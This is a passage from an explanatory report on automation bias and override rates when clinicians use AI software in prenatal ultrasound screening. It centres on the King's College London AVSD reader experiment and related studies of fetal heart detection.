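# Clinicians and AI errors in prenatal ultrasound: automation bias, override rates and detection

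## Prenatal screening, AI assistance and how reliance on it is measured

The anomaly scan is a mid-pregnancy ultrasound, usually at 18 to 21 weeks, in which a sonographer looks for structural abnormalities in the fetus. In this report, "sonographer" means anyone who performs the scan, whether they trained as a radiographer, midwife, nurse or doctor. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now save the required images, measure the fetus and, in some systems, classify the fetal heart as normal or abnormal. The software is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is the clinician, who sees its output and can reject it.

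Clinicians sometimes accept AI output that they should reject. Automation bias is the tendency to do this when their own reading would have been right. It is hard to measure because once a clinician has seen the output, nobody can observe the reading she would have made without it.

### What happens at an anomaly scan

During a fetal anomaly scan, the sonographer moves a probe across the abdomen, watches a live picture and saves a set of standard planes, defined cross-sections of the fetus such as the four-chamber view of the heart. In the UK, a national programme offers the scan between 18 weeks and 20 weeks 6 days and targets 11 conditions. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025), a trial run from King's College London, based its protocol on the programme's, with 13 standard planes to save and four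 measurements to take. A sonographer working by hand takes each measurement three times and chooses the best. After the scan, the sonographer decides between ordinary antenatal care, a repeat scan (because the fetus lay awkwardly, for instance) and referral to specialists.

The sonographer usually acquires and interprets the images at the same visit. A chest X-ray is a complete image that a second person can read the next day, but someone reviewing saved ultrasound images cannot check a fetal structure that the sonographer never brought into view.

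Poor attendance explains very few of the serious defects that go undetected until birth. In England, 134,904 of 136,420 eligible women (98.9%) had the scan in the third quarter of 2024–25, according to the government's *Antenatal and newborn screening KPI data*, and no region fell below 98.3%.

### How often serious defects go undetected

Much of the concern is about congenital heart disease (CHD), a structural heart abnormality present at birth. It affects nearly 0.8% of live births, and a prenatal diagnosis lets the mother give birth where a heart team is ready. D'Alberti, Patey and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*, cite an earlier meta-analysis of critical defects. In that analysis, 0.3% of infants diagnosed before birth died before surgery, compared with 3.0% of those diagnosed after birth.

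About half of the babies who need heart surgery are diagnosed before birth. Day and colleagues put the UK figure at 50.4%. NICOR (2022), the institute that audits heart procedures nationally, gave 52% for infants who needed a procedure in their first year, for 2020/21, with variation between centres. In *Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025*, the campaign group Molly's Missing Views (2025) quotes the institute's March 2025 report as describing a five-year plateau at 52%. US rates look similar. Emily Ribeiro of the University of Florida and colleagues examined 108,512 infants who had heart procedures at 123 US centres between 2006 and mid-2023. Detection rose throughout the period but ranged from 43.6% to 56.2% by region and from 13.1% to 77.1% by type of defect, according to HealthDay's *Prenatal detection rates of congenital heart disease increasing over time*.

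All these figures count only babies who had an operation. *Congenital heart disease in England* (2026) linked England's anomaly register, heart audit and death records for 2018 to 2020 to count every known case. Of the 11,265 cases, 63.7% were detected before birth. Part of the gap arises because 1,766 of these pregnancies ended in termination and so never entered a surgical audit. If every termination followed a prenatal diagnosis, excluding them would lower the detection rate to about 57%. "About half" is therefore right for babies who go on to surgery, but it somewhat understates how well screening detects heart disease overall.

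Detection also depends heavily on the defect. In *Detection rates of a national fetal anomaly screening programme*, Aldridge, Pandya and colleagues (2022) audited 12,694 diagnoses in England over three years. They report on 14 conditions, counting four heart defects separately. The anomaly scan found 92.7% of cases of hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is severely underdeveloped, and 84.9% of cases of transposition of the great arteries, in which the two main vessels leave the wrong chambers. It found 69.2% of cases of atrioventricular septal defect (AVSD), in which the centre of the heart fails to close. Outside the heart, detection ranged from 98.7% for absence of both kidneys to 59.4% for exomphalos, in which abdominal organs protrude into the umbilical cord.

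Some of the low detection rates at the anomaly scan are less alarming than they look, because most cases of the conditions that fell short of the programme's expectations had already been found before that scan. *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) notes that detection of atrioventricular septal defects (AVSD) rises from 69.2% to 79.4% when first-trimester findings are included.

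In the *Congenital heart disease in England* cohort, clinicians found 94.2% of hypoplastic left hearts before birth but only 18.9% of cases of total anomalous pulmonary venous connection, in which the veins from the lungs drain to the wrong place. This defect and coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, are easy to miss because they barely change the four-chamber view. A valve may not have narrowed by 20 weeks, in which case even a flawless scan would miss the defect. The fetal heart is also small and beats fast, so experienced operators work out its structure by sweeping the ultrasound beam through it, but this skill varies between screening departments.

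*Critical congenital heart disease* reports that one tertiary hospital and two affiliated sites, covering 49,950 pregnancies between 2019 and 2022, detected 93% of transpositions and between 85% and 100% of the defects that leave a newborn dependent on a fetal blood vessel staying open. These figures cover only the most severe disease and include terminated pregnancies, so they are not directly comparable with the 52%. Still, experienced operators using ordinary equipment can evidently find most critical defects.

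### Three jobs for the software

A sonographer can miss a visible defect by never obtaining the view that shows it, or by obtaining the view and reading it as normal. Different software addresses each error, and the sonographer can correct different things in each case.

Capture-and-measure software deals with the first problem by recognising standard planes in the live video, saving them and taking measurements. *Artificial Intelligence and Sonography* (Australasian Sonographers Association, 2025) lists automated fetal measurements, live feedback on image quality and checklists for completeness among the tools already reaching ultrasound machines. In the King's College London trial, the sonographer saw a progress bar for each plane and a running estimate of each measurement, shown with an error margin on a scale of normal values. After the scan, she could accept the software's chosen image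 for a plane or pick from eight alternatives. The software made no diagnosis. Errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch because the sonographer can see on the screen that an image is poor. A less visible risk is that she could move on from a structure she has not properly looked at because the progress bar is full.

Software that flags abnormal findings is advisory. Its output may be a single word, a percentage or a coloured overlay on the image, and the clinician can overrule it by dismissing a warning or by referring a fetus whose heart it classified as normal. Dismissing a true warning means a baby with a heart defect is born without a care plan, while accepting a false one frightens the parents of a healthy fetus and sends them to a specialist clinic. The clinician needs skill at reading fetal hearts to overrule the software well, but the software was bought because that skill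 is scarce.

When software selects images or video clips for later review, the decision passes to an expert, who sees them after the woman has gone home. The expert can reject anything she receives and ask for a repeat scan, but she cannot correct an omission she does not know about. If the software leaves out the ten seconds of video in which the defect was visible, she will miss it however carefully she looks, unless the department also gives her a sample of the excluded material.

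These tasks need different tests. The measures below fit flagging software best, because the software and the clinician answer the same yes-or-no question and both answers can be independently checked.

### Overrides, right and wrong

A hypothetical study uses 100 stored scans, 50 of abnormal hearts and 50 of normal ones. The correct classifications come from a reference standard, such as an expert panel or the diagnosis after birth. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader, human or software, classifies as abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases classified as normal. If the software correctly classifies 45 of the abnormal hearts and 35 of the normal ones, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. It is right on 80 scans and wrong on 20. A group of clinicians then reads the same scans with the software's classification on the screen.

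| | Clinicians' final answer right | Clinicians' final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Software wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The 8 are correct overrides, in which the software was wrong and the clinicians gave the right answer. The 4 are wrongful overrides, in which the clinicians rejected a correct answer from the software. The correct override rate is 8 out of the 20 wrong outputs, or 40%, and the wrongful override rate is 4 out of the 80 right ones, or 5%. These rates depend on the denominator, so readers need to check which one a study used. Dividing the same 8 by all 12 disagreements gives 67%, and dividing by all 100 scans gives 8%.

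Clinicians and software were both wrong on the remaining 12 scans. The table does not show what the clinicians would have answered on their own, so it does not establish a 60% rate of automation bias.

Two groups could both produce this table, with the same 40% override rate, even if the software affected them differently. Suppose the first group, reading without the software, had been right on 8 of the 20 scans that the software gets wrong and on 70 of the other 80. With the software, they still get 8 of the 20 right, so the 12 mistakes they share with it are ones they were already making, and they improve from 70 to 76 on the other 80. This group shows no sign of automation bias. Suppose the second group, reading alone, had been right on 16 of the 20 and 68 of the 80. The software's errors lose them 8 correct answers and its correct outputs gain them 8, so their total is 84 with or without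 it. In this group, automation bias has cancelled out the software's entire benefit.

The unassisted baseline, which is how clinicians perform on the same cases without seeing the software's output, separates the groups. The cases have to be the same because difficulty varies. In their 2024 experiment on AVSD, Day and colleagues found that clinicians working alone did worse on the images the software got wrong than on the rest, so an average over all images would have overstated their baseline accuracy. On those difficult images, clinicians were right 76.1% of the time alone and 69.3% of the time when shown the software's wrong answer. Reporting only that they went along with 31% of the software's errors would have been accurate but badly misleading, since they got about 24% of the same images wrong without the software.

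Even that drop of about 7 points is a net figure. Some readers who would have been right accept the software's wrong answer, while others go from wrong to right, perhaps because an odd answer makes them look again. Readers also sometimes change their answers when they read the same image twice, with or without software. A strict count of automation bias therefore requires each clinician's answers on each case with and without the software, and ideally a measure of how often those answers change between identical readings.

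Such pairing is possible with stored images but hard in live scanning, because a sonographer cannot scan the same fetus a second time without being influenced by the first scan. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI use by sonographers, found no experiment that had exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during real-time scanning. The review also says that all the controlled evidence on automation bias comes from outside ultrasound. This overlooks the AVSD experiment, but that experiment used still images and the software's naturally occurring errors, so it does not contradict the review's finding about live scanning.

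### How accurate the software is on its own

Most published research measures the software alone. D'Alberti, Patey and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 2020 to 2024 of AI for detecting fetal heart abnormalities, with images or video from 30,121 fetuses. For distinguishing normal from abnormal hearts, pooled sensitivity was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.93) and pooled specificity was 0.91 (0.84 to 0.95). Sensitivity was 0.92 for software that looked for one particular defect, but 0.85 for software that had to detect a mixture of defects, as an anomaly scan requires.

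The software's sensitivity of 0.89 is not directly comparable with the detection rate of a screening programme that finds about half of the babies who need surgery. The programme's rate counts every missed defect, including those that nobody managed to image, whereas the software was tested on images that had already been obtained, and some of the studies used only high-quality ones. Thirteen of the 15 studies took their scans from university or tertiary hospitals, and just two used scans from community screening, where the software could help most. In some datasets, 30% to 60% of the hearts were abnormal, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. With so few abnormal hearts, a specificity of 0.91 means that most warnings would be false.

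The pooled figures are also partly reconstructed. Only one study published its full counts of right and wrong calls, so the reviewers calculated the rest from reported sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Where a study tested several models, they used the one with the highest specificity. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low and expect real-world performance to be weaker. Two of them advise Intelligent Ultrasound, an ultrasound software company, which if anything makes their caution more persuasive.

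Eleven of the studies compared the software with clinicians. The software generally did better than trainees and junior sonographers and slightly worse than specialists in fetal cardiology. The studies tested a median of only six clinicians each, who knew what the task was and expected far more heart defects than they would see in a normal week. That expectation changes how clinicians search the images, which could raise or lower their scores, and the studies provide no way to tell which.

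Only two of the 15 studies in the review showed clinicians doing better with the software's help than without it. This finding matters more for understanding reliance than the pooled accuracy does.

### From the software's accuracy to the pair's

When a hospital buys flagging software, the performance it gets is that of the software and clinicians together. Their joint accuracy is the share of cases the software gets right times the share of those that clinicians leave alone, plus the share it gets wrong times the correct override rate. In the worked example, this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84.

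The software's developer can report only the first of these quantities. If clinicians using the same software corrected 16 of its 20 errors instead of 8, they and the software together would reach 92% accuracy. If clinicians used better software, right on 88 scans out of 100, but copied whatever it told them, the combined accuracy would be 88%, lower than with the weaker software.

In the AVSD experiment, software that was less accurate than the clinicians (79.8% against 84.4%) still raised their accuracy to 86.5%. This can happen only if the software and the clinicians make different mistakes and the clinicians can tell, at least some of the time, which of them is wrong. A study that only compares the software's accuracy with the clinicians', however large, does not measure that ability.

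Trust calibration means that operators trust the software's output when it is correct, and distrust and overrule it when it is wrong. Day, Mathew and colleagues discussed the idea in a 2023 paper, *Sonographer interaction with artificial intelligence: collaboration or conflict?*, and defined it this way in their experiment the following year. In the table's terms, a well-calibrated group has a high correct override rate and a low wrongful override rate. Either rate alone is easy to achieve, because a clinician can correct every software error by rejecting everything, or avoid wrongful overrides by accepting everything.

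Automation bias is one way calibration can fail. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard an algorithm that performs better than they do. Most research on aversion concerns forecasting, where people lose faith in an algorithm very quickly after seeing it err but are more patient with a human who makes the same errors, according to *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*. Sonographers may well behave differently, but frequent false alarms could lead them to disregard a tool too.

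To calibrate her trust in software, a clinician needs something in the individual case, in the image or in the output, that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one. She cannot tell from the software's average accuracy which answers to reject. Suppose she knows that the software is right 80% of the time and so accepts 80% of its answers, chosen without regard to the image. Out of 100 answers, she keeps 64 of the 80 right ones and overturns 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct. Accepting every answer would have given her 80. D'Alberti and colleagues regard the best way to provide this case-specific information as unsettled. They add that even less is known about cases in which the software is right and the clinician, looking at the same heart, is sure that it is wrong.

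## Ten clinicians and one heart defect: the King's College London experiment

Day and colleagues tested two forms of this case-specific information, a score showing the software's confidence and a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced its output. They compared both with a verdict of "normal" or "AVSD" alone. Ten clinicians read the same 500 images without help and with each kind of help, so their assisted and unassisted readings can be compared on identical cases. The experiment was small and, in several respects, very different from an anomaly scan.

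### The images, the readers and the four conditions

A healthy heart has separate valves on its left and right sides, between the upper and lower chambers. In AVSD, the walls between the chambers have a hole, and a single or partly divided valve serves both sides, according to *Atrioventricular septal defects*, a guide from the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG). The defect is at the centre of the heart, called the crux, which the four-chamber view shows. A clinician can therefore diagnose AVSD from one standard plane, which made it convenient for an experiment. AVSD also matters clinically because many affected fetuses have a chromosomal disorder.

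The software was a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network. Day and colleagues developed it on 121,130 still frames from ultrasound videos of 98 normal hearts and 75 with AVSD, after sorting the videos by hand and keeping only high-quality four-chamber views. For the experiment, they drew 500 frames at random from those not used for training, half normal and half AVSD. These came from only 36 fetuses, 20 with normal hearts and 16 with AVSD, an average of about 14 frames each.

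All ten readers worked at a specialist fetal cardiology centre. Two were consultants, with 22 and 7 years at that level. Five were sonographers with an average of 14 years in fetal ultrasound. The other three were doctors training in paediatric cardiology, each with less than a year's experience of fetal hearts.

Every reader saw every image four times: once alone, once with the software's classification, once with a confidence score added, and once with a heat map beside the image as well. That made 2,000 readings per person and 20,000 in all. Each time, the reader had to choose "normal" or "AVSD" and could not answer "unsure". Before starting, the readers learned how accurate the software was and that half the images showed AVSD, and they received some teaching on how to interpret the scores and heat maps.

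The 2,000 readings came in random order, which stops fatigue or practice from favouring one condition. But a reader saw the plain version of an image before the other three only about a quarter of the time; otherwise, she had already seen the same image with the software's verdict attached. Few people could remember one grey image among hundreds, but they might remember a distinctive heart that came up more than 50 times. Such memories would make aided and unaided answers more alike, so the experiment may slightly understate both the software's help and its harm.

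### How the software produced its scores and heat maps

A network of this kind ends by computing a raw number, z, which is positive when the image looks more like AVSD and negative when it looks more like a normal heart. A standard formula converts z into a probability of AVSD:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An image with z = 4 gets a probability of 98%. Networks tend to produce values that are too extreme, so the defect might be present in only 85% of the images that score 98%.

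Temperature scaling is a simple correction for this. The developers divide every z by the same positive constant, the temperature T, before applying the formula. With T = 2, the image that scored 98% now scores 88%. They choose the T whose probabilities best fit the known diagnoses of images kept out of training. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of z, so the network's diagnosis stays the same and only its stated confidence changes. Because T is the same for every image, the method cannot single out the images a clinician most needs to know about, those on which the network is both very confident and wrong.

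Day and colleagues showed the result as a percentage likelihood of AVSD, so a confident "normal" appeared as a low number, such as 4%. They fitted the temperature on a validation set, and the 500 frames in the experiment came from their test and validation sets. The scores may therefore have been somewhat better calibrated in the experiment than they would be on new patients.

The heat maps were made with gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or grad-CAM. As an image passes through the network, each layer turns it into a stack of coarser grids, known as feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and weights each map by how much the score for a given diagnosis would change if the map's values rose slightly. It then adds the weighted maps together, discards negative totals and enlarges the result to the size of the original image. Red and yellow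 mark the areas that influenced the diagnosis most, and green and blue those that influenced it least.

In a standard ResNet50 the last grid is usually only 7 squares by 7, so the coloured patches are blurred. They also show where the network found something, but not what it found. A red patch over the crux could mean that the network had detected a single valve or mistaken a shadow for one.

### Overall accuracy

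Seeing the software's verdict without further information raised the clinicians' accuracy from 84.4% to 86.5%, although the software's own accuracy was only 79.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was in sensitivity, which rose from 82.7% to 86.6%, while specificity barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.4%.

The paper reports a p value below 0.001 for the gain in accuracy, which overstates the certainty of the result. The confidence interval around the clinicians' 84.4% runs from 83.4% to 85.4%, about as narrow as 5,000 independent readings would give. But these 5,000 readings came from ten people looking at 36 hearts, and frames of the same heart resemble one another. An analysis that accounted for this would give wider intervals, perhaps much wider. The improvement is still plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

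The software was weak by the standards of the field. Its specificity was 72.8%, compared with 91% in the studies that D'Alberti and colleagues pooled, and its sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with 92% for software aimed at a single defect. The gap may exist partly because one frame is harder to judge than a set of images or a video. Newer commercial software appears stronger. Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence System Accurately Detects Fetal Ultrasound Findings*, described a system that looks for signs of major heart defects in general. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound* (2025) tested software with obstetricians on 200 stored examinations.

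The three trainees gained more from the verdict than their seven senior colleagues:

| | Image alone | With the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants and sonographers | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Trainees | 77.7% | 81.0% |

The trainees' sensitivity rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, with almost no change in specificity. But with the software they scored 81.0%, hardly better than the 79.8% the software scored alone, which falls within the interval around their result (78.9% to 83.0%). So the paper's main claim, that clinicians and software together beat either alone, is better supported for experienced staff than for trainees. The two consultants, taken separately, showed no statistically significant improvement, though two readers are too few to tell.

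### When the software was right and when it was wrong

The software was right on 399 of the 500 images and wrong on 101. The effects on the clinicians' accuracy are much larger when these two groups are analysed separately than when they are combined.

| What the clinicians saw | All 500 images | Software right (399) | Software wrong (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 84.4% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
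| Verdict added | 86.5% | 90.8% | 69.3% |
| Confidence score added | 85.0% | 90.1% | 64.9% |
| Heat map added | 85.8% | 90.7% | 66.4% (printed as 64.4%) |

A correct verdict from the software raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 6.8. There were only two possible answers, so a clinician who correctly classified one of the 101 images the software got wrong had overridden it. Clinicians' 69.3% accuracy on those images with the bare verdict is therefore also their correct override rate. They wrongly overrode 9.2% of correct verdicts.

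Of the software's 101 errors, 33 were misses, in which it classified an AVSD as normal, and 68 were false alarms. Clinicians judged the missed images correctly 72.1% of the time alone and 65.2% of the time with the software's verdict. On the false alarms, their accuracy fell from 78.1% to 71.3%. The two drops are almost the same size, which is a little surprising, because most clinicians would think it worse to miss a heart defect than to refer a healthy fetus. However, neither mistake had consequences in the experiment. The 33 misses came from at most 16 fetuses, and if two or three unusual hearts accounted for most of them, the figures for misses could be quite different in another sample.

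Proportional changes are a fairer measure of the clinicians' trust calibration than raw point changes, because the clinicians had far more correct answers to lose when the software was wrong than mistakes to fix when it was right. When the software was right, clinicians reading alone were wrong 13.5% of the time, and seeing its verdict reduced that by 4.3 points, or about a third. When the software was wrong, clinicians reading alone were right 76.1% of the time, and seeing its verdict reduced that by 6.8 points, or about one eleventh. They apparently deferred to the software much more readily when they were mistaken than when they were right. Uncertainty could explain this, because a clinician who has misjudged an image is often unsure of it and will defer more easily than one who can plainly see two valves.

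Both fractions are net changes, and the published tables do not give the number of answers that switched in each direction. McNemar's test, which Day and colleagues used, is calculated from those counts, so publishing them would show directly how often a wrong AI verdict led a clinician to abandon a correct answer.

### Gains, losses and the break-even point

The clinicians' overall accuracy rose because the software was right about four times as often as it was wrong. Seeing its verdict raised their accuracy by 4.3 points on the 79.8% of images it got right and lowered it by 6.8 points on the 20.2% it got wrong. Weighted by those shares, the gain was 3.4 points and the loss 1.4, for a net improvement of about 2 points. Out of 5,000 readings, the clinicians gave 172 more correct answers on the first group of images and 69 fewer on the second.

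The same sum shows how accurate the software had to be to do more good than harm. If p is its accuracy, gains and losses balance when

p × 4.3 = (1 − p) × 6.8

which gives p = 6.8 / 11.1, or about 61%. On this arithmetic, software well below the clinicians' own standard could still help them.

The calculation assumes that the two effects stay at 4.3 and 6.8 points whatever the software's accuracy, and they probably would not. The readers knew how accurate this software was. If they had been told 61%, they would presumably have given its output less weight, which would shrink both effects. With better software, each error might do more harm, because the remaining errors could fall on harder images and clinicians would have more reason to believe the software. The 61% figure describes these readers using this software, so a hospital should not use it as a minimum standard.

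It also hides a large difference between normal and abnormal hearts:

| | Gain when software right | Loss when software wrong | Software's accuracy | Break-even accuracy | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSD images | 5.5 points | 6.9 points | 86.8% | 56% | +3.9 points |
| Normal images | 2.9 points | 6.8 points | 72.8% | 70% | +0.3 points |

On normal hearts, the software was only just above the break-even point. Clinicians were already right on 89.1% of those images, so a correct "normal" from the software helped little, and its frequent false alarms cancelled out most of that benefit. Half the images in the experiment showed AVSD, so the large gain on abnormal hearts raised the average considerably. Almost every heart in a screening clinic is normal, so the change in overall accuracy there would be close to the 0.3 points in the bottom row, even if clinicians behaved as they did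 in the experiment.

### The effect of scores and heat maps

Day and colleagues expected the extra information to help clinicians judge when to trust the software. A clinician might look again after seeing a low score, or reject the software's result if a red patch was in the wrong place. Neither type of information helped overall, and both made the software's errors harder to correct.

With a confidence score on screen, accuracy on the 101 wrong-verdict images fell to 64.9%, compared with 69.3% for the bare verdict. The worst result was on the 33 defects the software missed, where clinicians recognised AVSD in 72.1% of readings when working alone but only 58.8% when they could see the verdict and the score. The score did not make up for this on images where the software was right, so overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.0%, which was not significantly better than having no software. The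 seven experienced readers lost all they had gained from the bare verdict, with accuracy of 87.3% unaided, 88.8% with the verdict alone and 87.2% with the score added.

The heat-map result contains what looks like a misprint. The accepted manuscript gives accuracy on wrong-verdict images as 0.644, and so does the abstract that Day and colleagues published in the journal. Three other sets of numbers in the paper point to 0.664:

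- The confidence interval printed beside the figure runs from 0.634 to 0.693, and its midpoint is 0.6635.
- Clinicians in this condition were right on 57.9% of the 33 misses and 70.6% of the 68 false alarms, which averages to 66.4% across the 101 images.
- Overall accuracy with heat maps was 85.8% and accuracy on the right-verdict images was 90.7%, which is possible only if accuracy on the rest was about 66.4%.

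The abstract alone is not enough to confirm the figure, so anyone quoting it should check the full table in the journal's final version.

In the printed figures, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.9% when clinicians also saw the score, and to 64.4% when they saw the heat map as well. With the corrected figure, accuracy instead rose slightly, to 66.4%, when the heat map was added. The experiment cannot show whether heat maps do harm by themselves, because no group of readings paired the heat map with the verdict alone. The harm may have come mostly from the score, which was on screen in both conditions where accuracy was lower.

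The break-even accuracy follows the same pattern. It was 61% for the verdict alone, but the figures imply about 76% for the score and about 70% for the heat map. The software's accuracy was 79.8%, only slightly above the level needed for clinicians to benefit from it when the scores were shown.

### Why extra information might have made things worse

Day and colleagues' explanation is that the images the software misread were also difficult for the clinicians, and people rely more on advice when they are struggling. A percentage or a coloured overlay may then make a wrong verdict more convincing. This is plausible, but it better explains why clinicians would rely on any verdict for hard images than why a score would increase that reliance. A well-calibrated score should be close to 50% on hard images, which should discourage clinicians from relying on the verdict.

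The scores were probably not calibrated well enough to do that. Day and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling only partly corrects this. If the software often gave high confidence scores to wrong answers, clinicians who took the scores at face value would have done worse as a result. Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high scores led breast cancer clinicians to over-rely on software and low scores made them more cautious. If the same happened in the AVSD experiment, the harm would be concentrated in the high-confidence errors. The main results do not break accuracy down by score, so this remains untested.

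Calibration is also likely to be worse in everyday use than in an experiment. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review of software that recognises standard planes, reports that calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) doubled on data that differed from the training data. Ultrasound images routinely differ in this way because they vary with the machine, the probe, the stage of pregnancy and the mother's build.

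The percentage format may also have caused trouble. A clinician who sees "normal" next to "12%" has to work out that the software is 88% sure, and has to do this hundreds of times. Day and colleagues suggest replacing the percentage with a label such as "trusted", "not trusted" or "approach with caution". A label would be easier to read, but its reliability would still depend on the software's estimate, and a wrong answer marked "trusted" could do more harm than one marked 88%.

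Day and colleagues also examined heat maps from cases the software got wrong. In some, the colour lay outside the heart, which gave a clinician good reason to reject the result. In many others it lay over the crux, where a specialist would look for AVSD. The software had used the right part of the image and still reached the wrong conclusion, so the overlay could easily reassure a clinician. Such a heat map can reveal that the software used the wrong part of the image, but not that it misinterpreted the right part. Earlier X-ray research had produced more encouraging results for explanations, at least for doctors outside their own specialty. By contrast, Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, describe a trial with written cases in which explanations failed to undo most of the harm from a biased model.

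### How far the results apply to screening

Sonographers do not diagnose heart defects from single frames. Day and colleagues think the still images explain why their clinicians were less accurate than they would be in a whole examination. With moving images, a clinician would have more evidence against a wrong AI result, which could raise the correct override rate. But she would also be scanning, talking to the parents and keeping to an appointment time, all of which might lower it. The clinicians in the experiment also had to choose between "normal" and "AVSD", so they could not get a better image when one was doubtful, which would be the most natural response.

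A more serious limitation is that the readers knew half the images were abnormal. ISUOG's *Atrioventricular septal defect* puts the incidence at 0.19 to 0.31 per 1,000 live births, or roughly one in 5,300 to one in 3,200. A screening sonographer knows that AVSD is rare, so she would probably dismiss more of the AI's warnings, correct or incorrect, than readers who expected the defect in half the images. She would also have less reason to question a "normal" result, so the experiment may understate how often she would miss a defect that the AI had missed.

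The reliance on specialist staff also limits the study. Day and colleagues argue that the results held for far less experienced readers too, but the three trainees, though new to fetal hearts, had spent one to four years in paediatric cardiology, including ultrasound of children's hearts. A sonographer in a general antenatal clinic checks the whole fetus and may go for years without seeing an AVSD. She might gain more from the software than the trainees did, or be less able to tell when it is wrong.

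Every AVSD in the experiment came from a fetus whose defect had already been diagnosed before birth. The software is meant to find the defects that screening currently misses, and those may look different. Day and colleagues note that an obvious AVSD makes it easy to overrule the software when it wrongly labels the heart normal. If the missed cases are subtler, clinicians would overrule the software less often for the fetuses it was meant to help.

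### Later tests of the same question

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with different readers or better software. The King's group moved on to using the software to select clips for a remote expert, in *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* (Day, Venturini and colleagues, 2025). The closest later study of explanations in prenatal ultrasound, from Oxford, concerns the age of the fetus, not diagnosis.

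Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age from 65 images of the fetal head, without taking measurements. They first worked from the image alone, then at least a day later with the software's estimate, and after another gap with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed them beside similar-looking parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

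The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the software's estimate. It fell again to 14.3 with the explanation, but that further drop could easily be due to chance. The software alone was off by only 9.4 days on average, so participants in this study would have done better on average by copying it. In the AVSD experiment, by contrast, copying the software would have lowered the clinicians' accuracy. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and none of those in the study had trained to do it by eye, which may be why their own estimates were so inaccurate.

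Explanations brought no reliable benefit, though they also did not cause the general harm that Day and colleagues found. Six of the ten participants became more accurate with them, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Participants' confidence in their answers rose slightly. Because everyone saw the explanations last, some of these changes may reflect practice. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

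The participants also differed widely in how closely they followed the software. Two gave an answer within its suggested range on every image, with or without explanations, while another did so on 29% of images at first and 37% later. One found the explanations so off-putting that he or she stopped looking at the software's estimates.

Differences on that scale would affect how to read the AVSD results, which Day and colleagues report by professional group, not by individual. If one typical reader copied every verdict, that reader would get all 101 wrong-verdict images wrong. This alone would lower the ten-reader average on those images by 7.6 points, more than the observed drop of 6.8. One reader's copying could not account for the gains on the other 399 images, so some of the others must have used the verdicts too. But the 69.3% override rate could still reflect ten clinicians who each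 occasionally deferred to the AI, or one or two who nearly always did.

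## Eight abnormal findings on still images: the Sonio Suspect reader study

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader task than the King's College London study, in which heart specialists looked for a single defect. Its readers were also more like those who interpret ordinary scans. Thirteen US physicians looked for abnormalities of the heart, brain and abdomen in 750 still images, once alone and once with a commercial product called Sonio Suspect. Their accuracy rose far more than in the AVSD experiment, but when the software was wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer.

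Several of the authors work for Sonio, the Paris company that makes the software. *AI Assistance Enhances Physician Performance in Identifying Congenital Malformations* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract about an earlier version, lists five of the nine authors as affiliated with the company. The ultrasound manufacturer Samsung Medison has signed an agreement to buy Sonio, according to AuntMinnie's *Samsung Medison to acquire Sonio*. The study's data are not public, but the researchers offer them on reasonable request.

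### How the software reaches a result

Sonio Suspect analyses one image at a time. It identifies the standard plane, locates the structures that should be visible in it, and checks whether any of them is missing, misplaced or an unusual size. In a four-chamber view, it looks for only two abnormalities: a ventricle (a lower chamber of the heart) that is absent or out of proportion to the other, and thoracic situs inversus, in which the organs of the chest are reversed left to right. AVSD is not on its list, so a heart with that defect could correctly receive "Not Suspected" for both findings.

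For each finding, the screen shows "Suspected" if the software has detected it and "Not Suspected" if it has not. A third result, "Can't be Analyzed", appears when the software fails to detect a structure it needs or when the user has entered the position of the fetus as "other or unknown", according to the clearance summary from the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025). In the reader study, only the two findings about reversed organs could produce this third result. Left and right on an ultrasound image depend on how the fetus is lying, so the software cannot determine them without the position of the fetus. The user can change any result to "Present" or "Not Present".

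In June 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a version of Sonio Suspect that uses the same algorithm and decision thresholds but runs inside other companies' ultrasound machines. Those companies will design their own displays, so physicians may respond to the results differently than they did in the study.

### The images, the readers and the reference standard

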